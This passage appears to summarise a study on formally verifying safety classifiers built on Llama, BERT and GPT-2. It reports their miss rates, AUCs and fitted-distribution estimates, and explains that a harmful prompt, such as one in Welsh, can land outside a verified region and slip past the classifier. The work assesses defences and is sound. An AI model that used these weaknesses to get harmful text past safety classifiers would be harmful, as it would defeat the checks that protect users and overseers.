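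The Llama classifier shows how little a small test with no misses can establish. It caught all 100 harmful test records, which is consistent with a miss rate of up to 3%, but it gave one of the 10,000 records in the larger collection a score of 0.003, far below its threshold of 0.80. The BERT and GPT-2 classifiers each still missed at least one record in that collection even when the threshold was lowered to the lowest score of any harmful test record, 0.13 for BERT and 0.15 for GPT-2.

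The paper also tries a weaker guarantee. It fits overlapping bell-shaped distributions to the harmful records' numbers and calculates how much of the fitted distributions lies above the threshold. At the thresholds in the table, the result was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. GPT-2 had the highest percentage but was the worst at separating harmful from harmless test records, with an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.96 for BERT and 0.99 for Llama. The percentages describe the fitted distributions, and real harmful texts may be distributed differently.

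The researchers trained all three classifiers themselves and tested only toxicity, so the results don't show whether a commercial classifier for weapons questions would fail. The proof covers only the classifier's last step, not where the earlier steps will place a new text. Nobody can turn a failing corner back into words to check whether it matters.

Even if a box passed, the proof would cover only the texts that land inside it. A single box for the Llama classifier contained 23% of the harmful records that the researchers had held back. A harmful Welsh prompt could land outside the box and get past the classifier without contradicting the proof.

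Suppose a box did pass, and all 100 new harmful texts in a sample fell inside it. At 95% confidence, up to 3% of such texts could still fall outside, where the proof doesn't apply. The developer could get the same 3% limit by running the classifier on those 100 texts and seeing no misses. The proof would add protection against an attacker who keeps rewording a request, because no wording could succeed while its numbers stayed inside the box.
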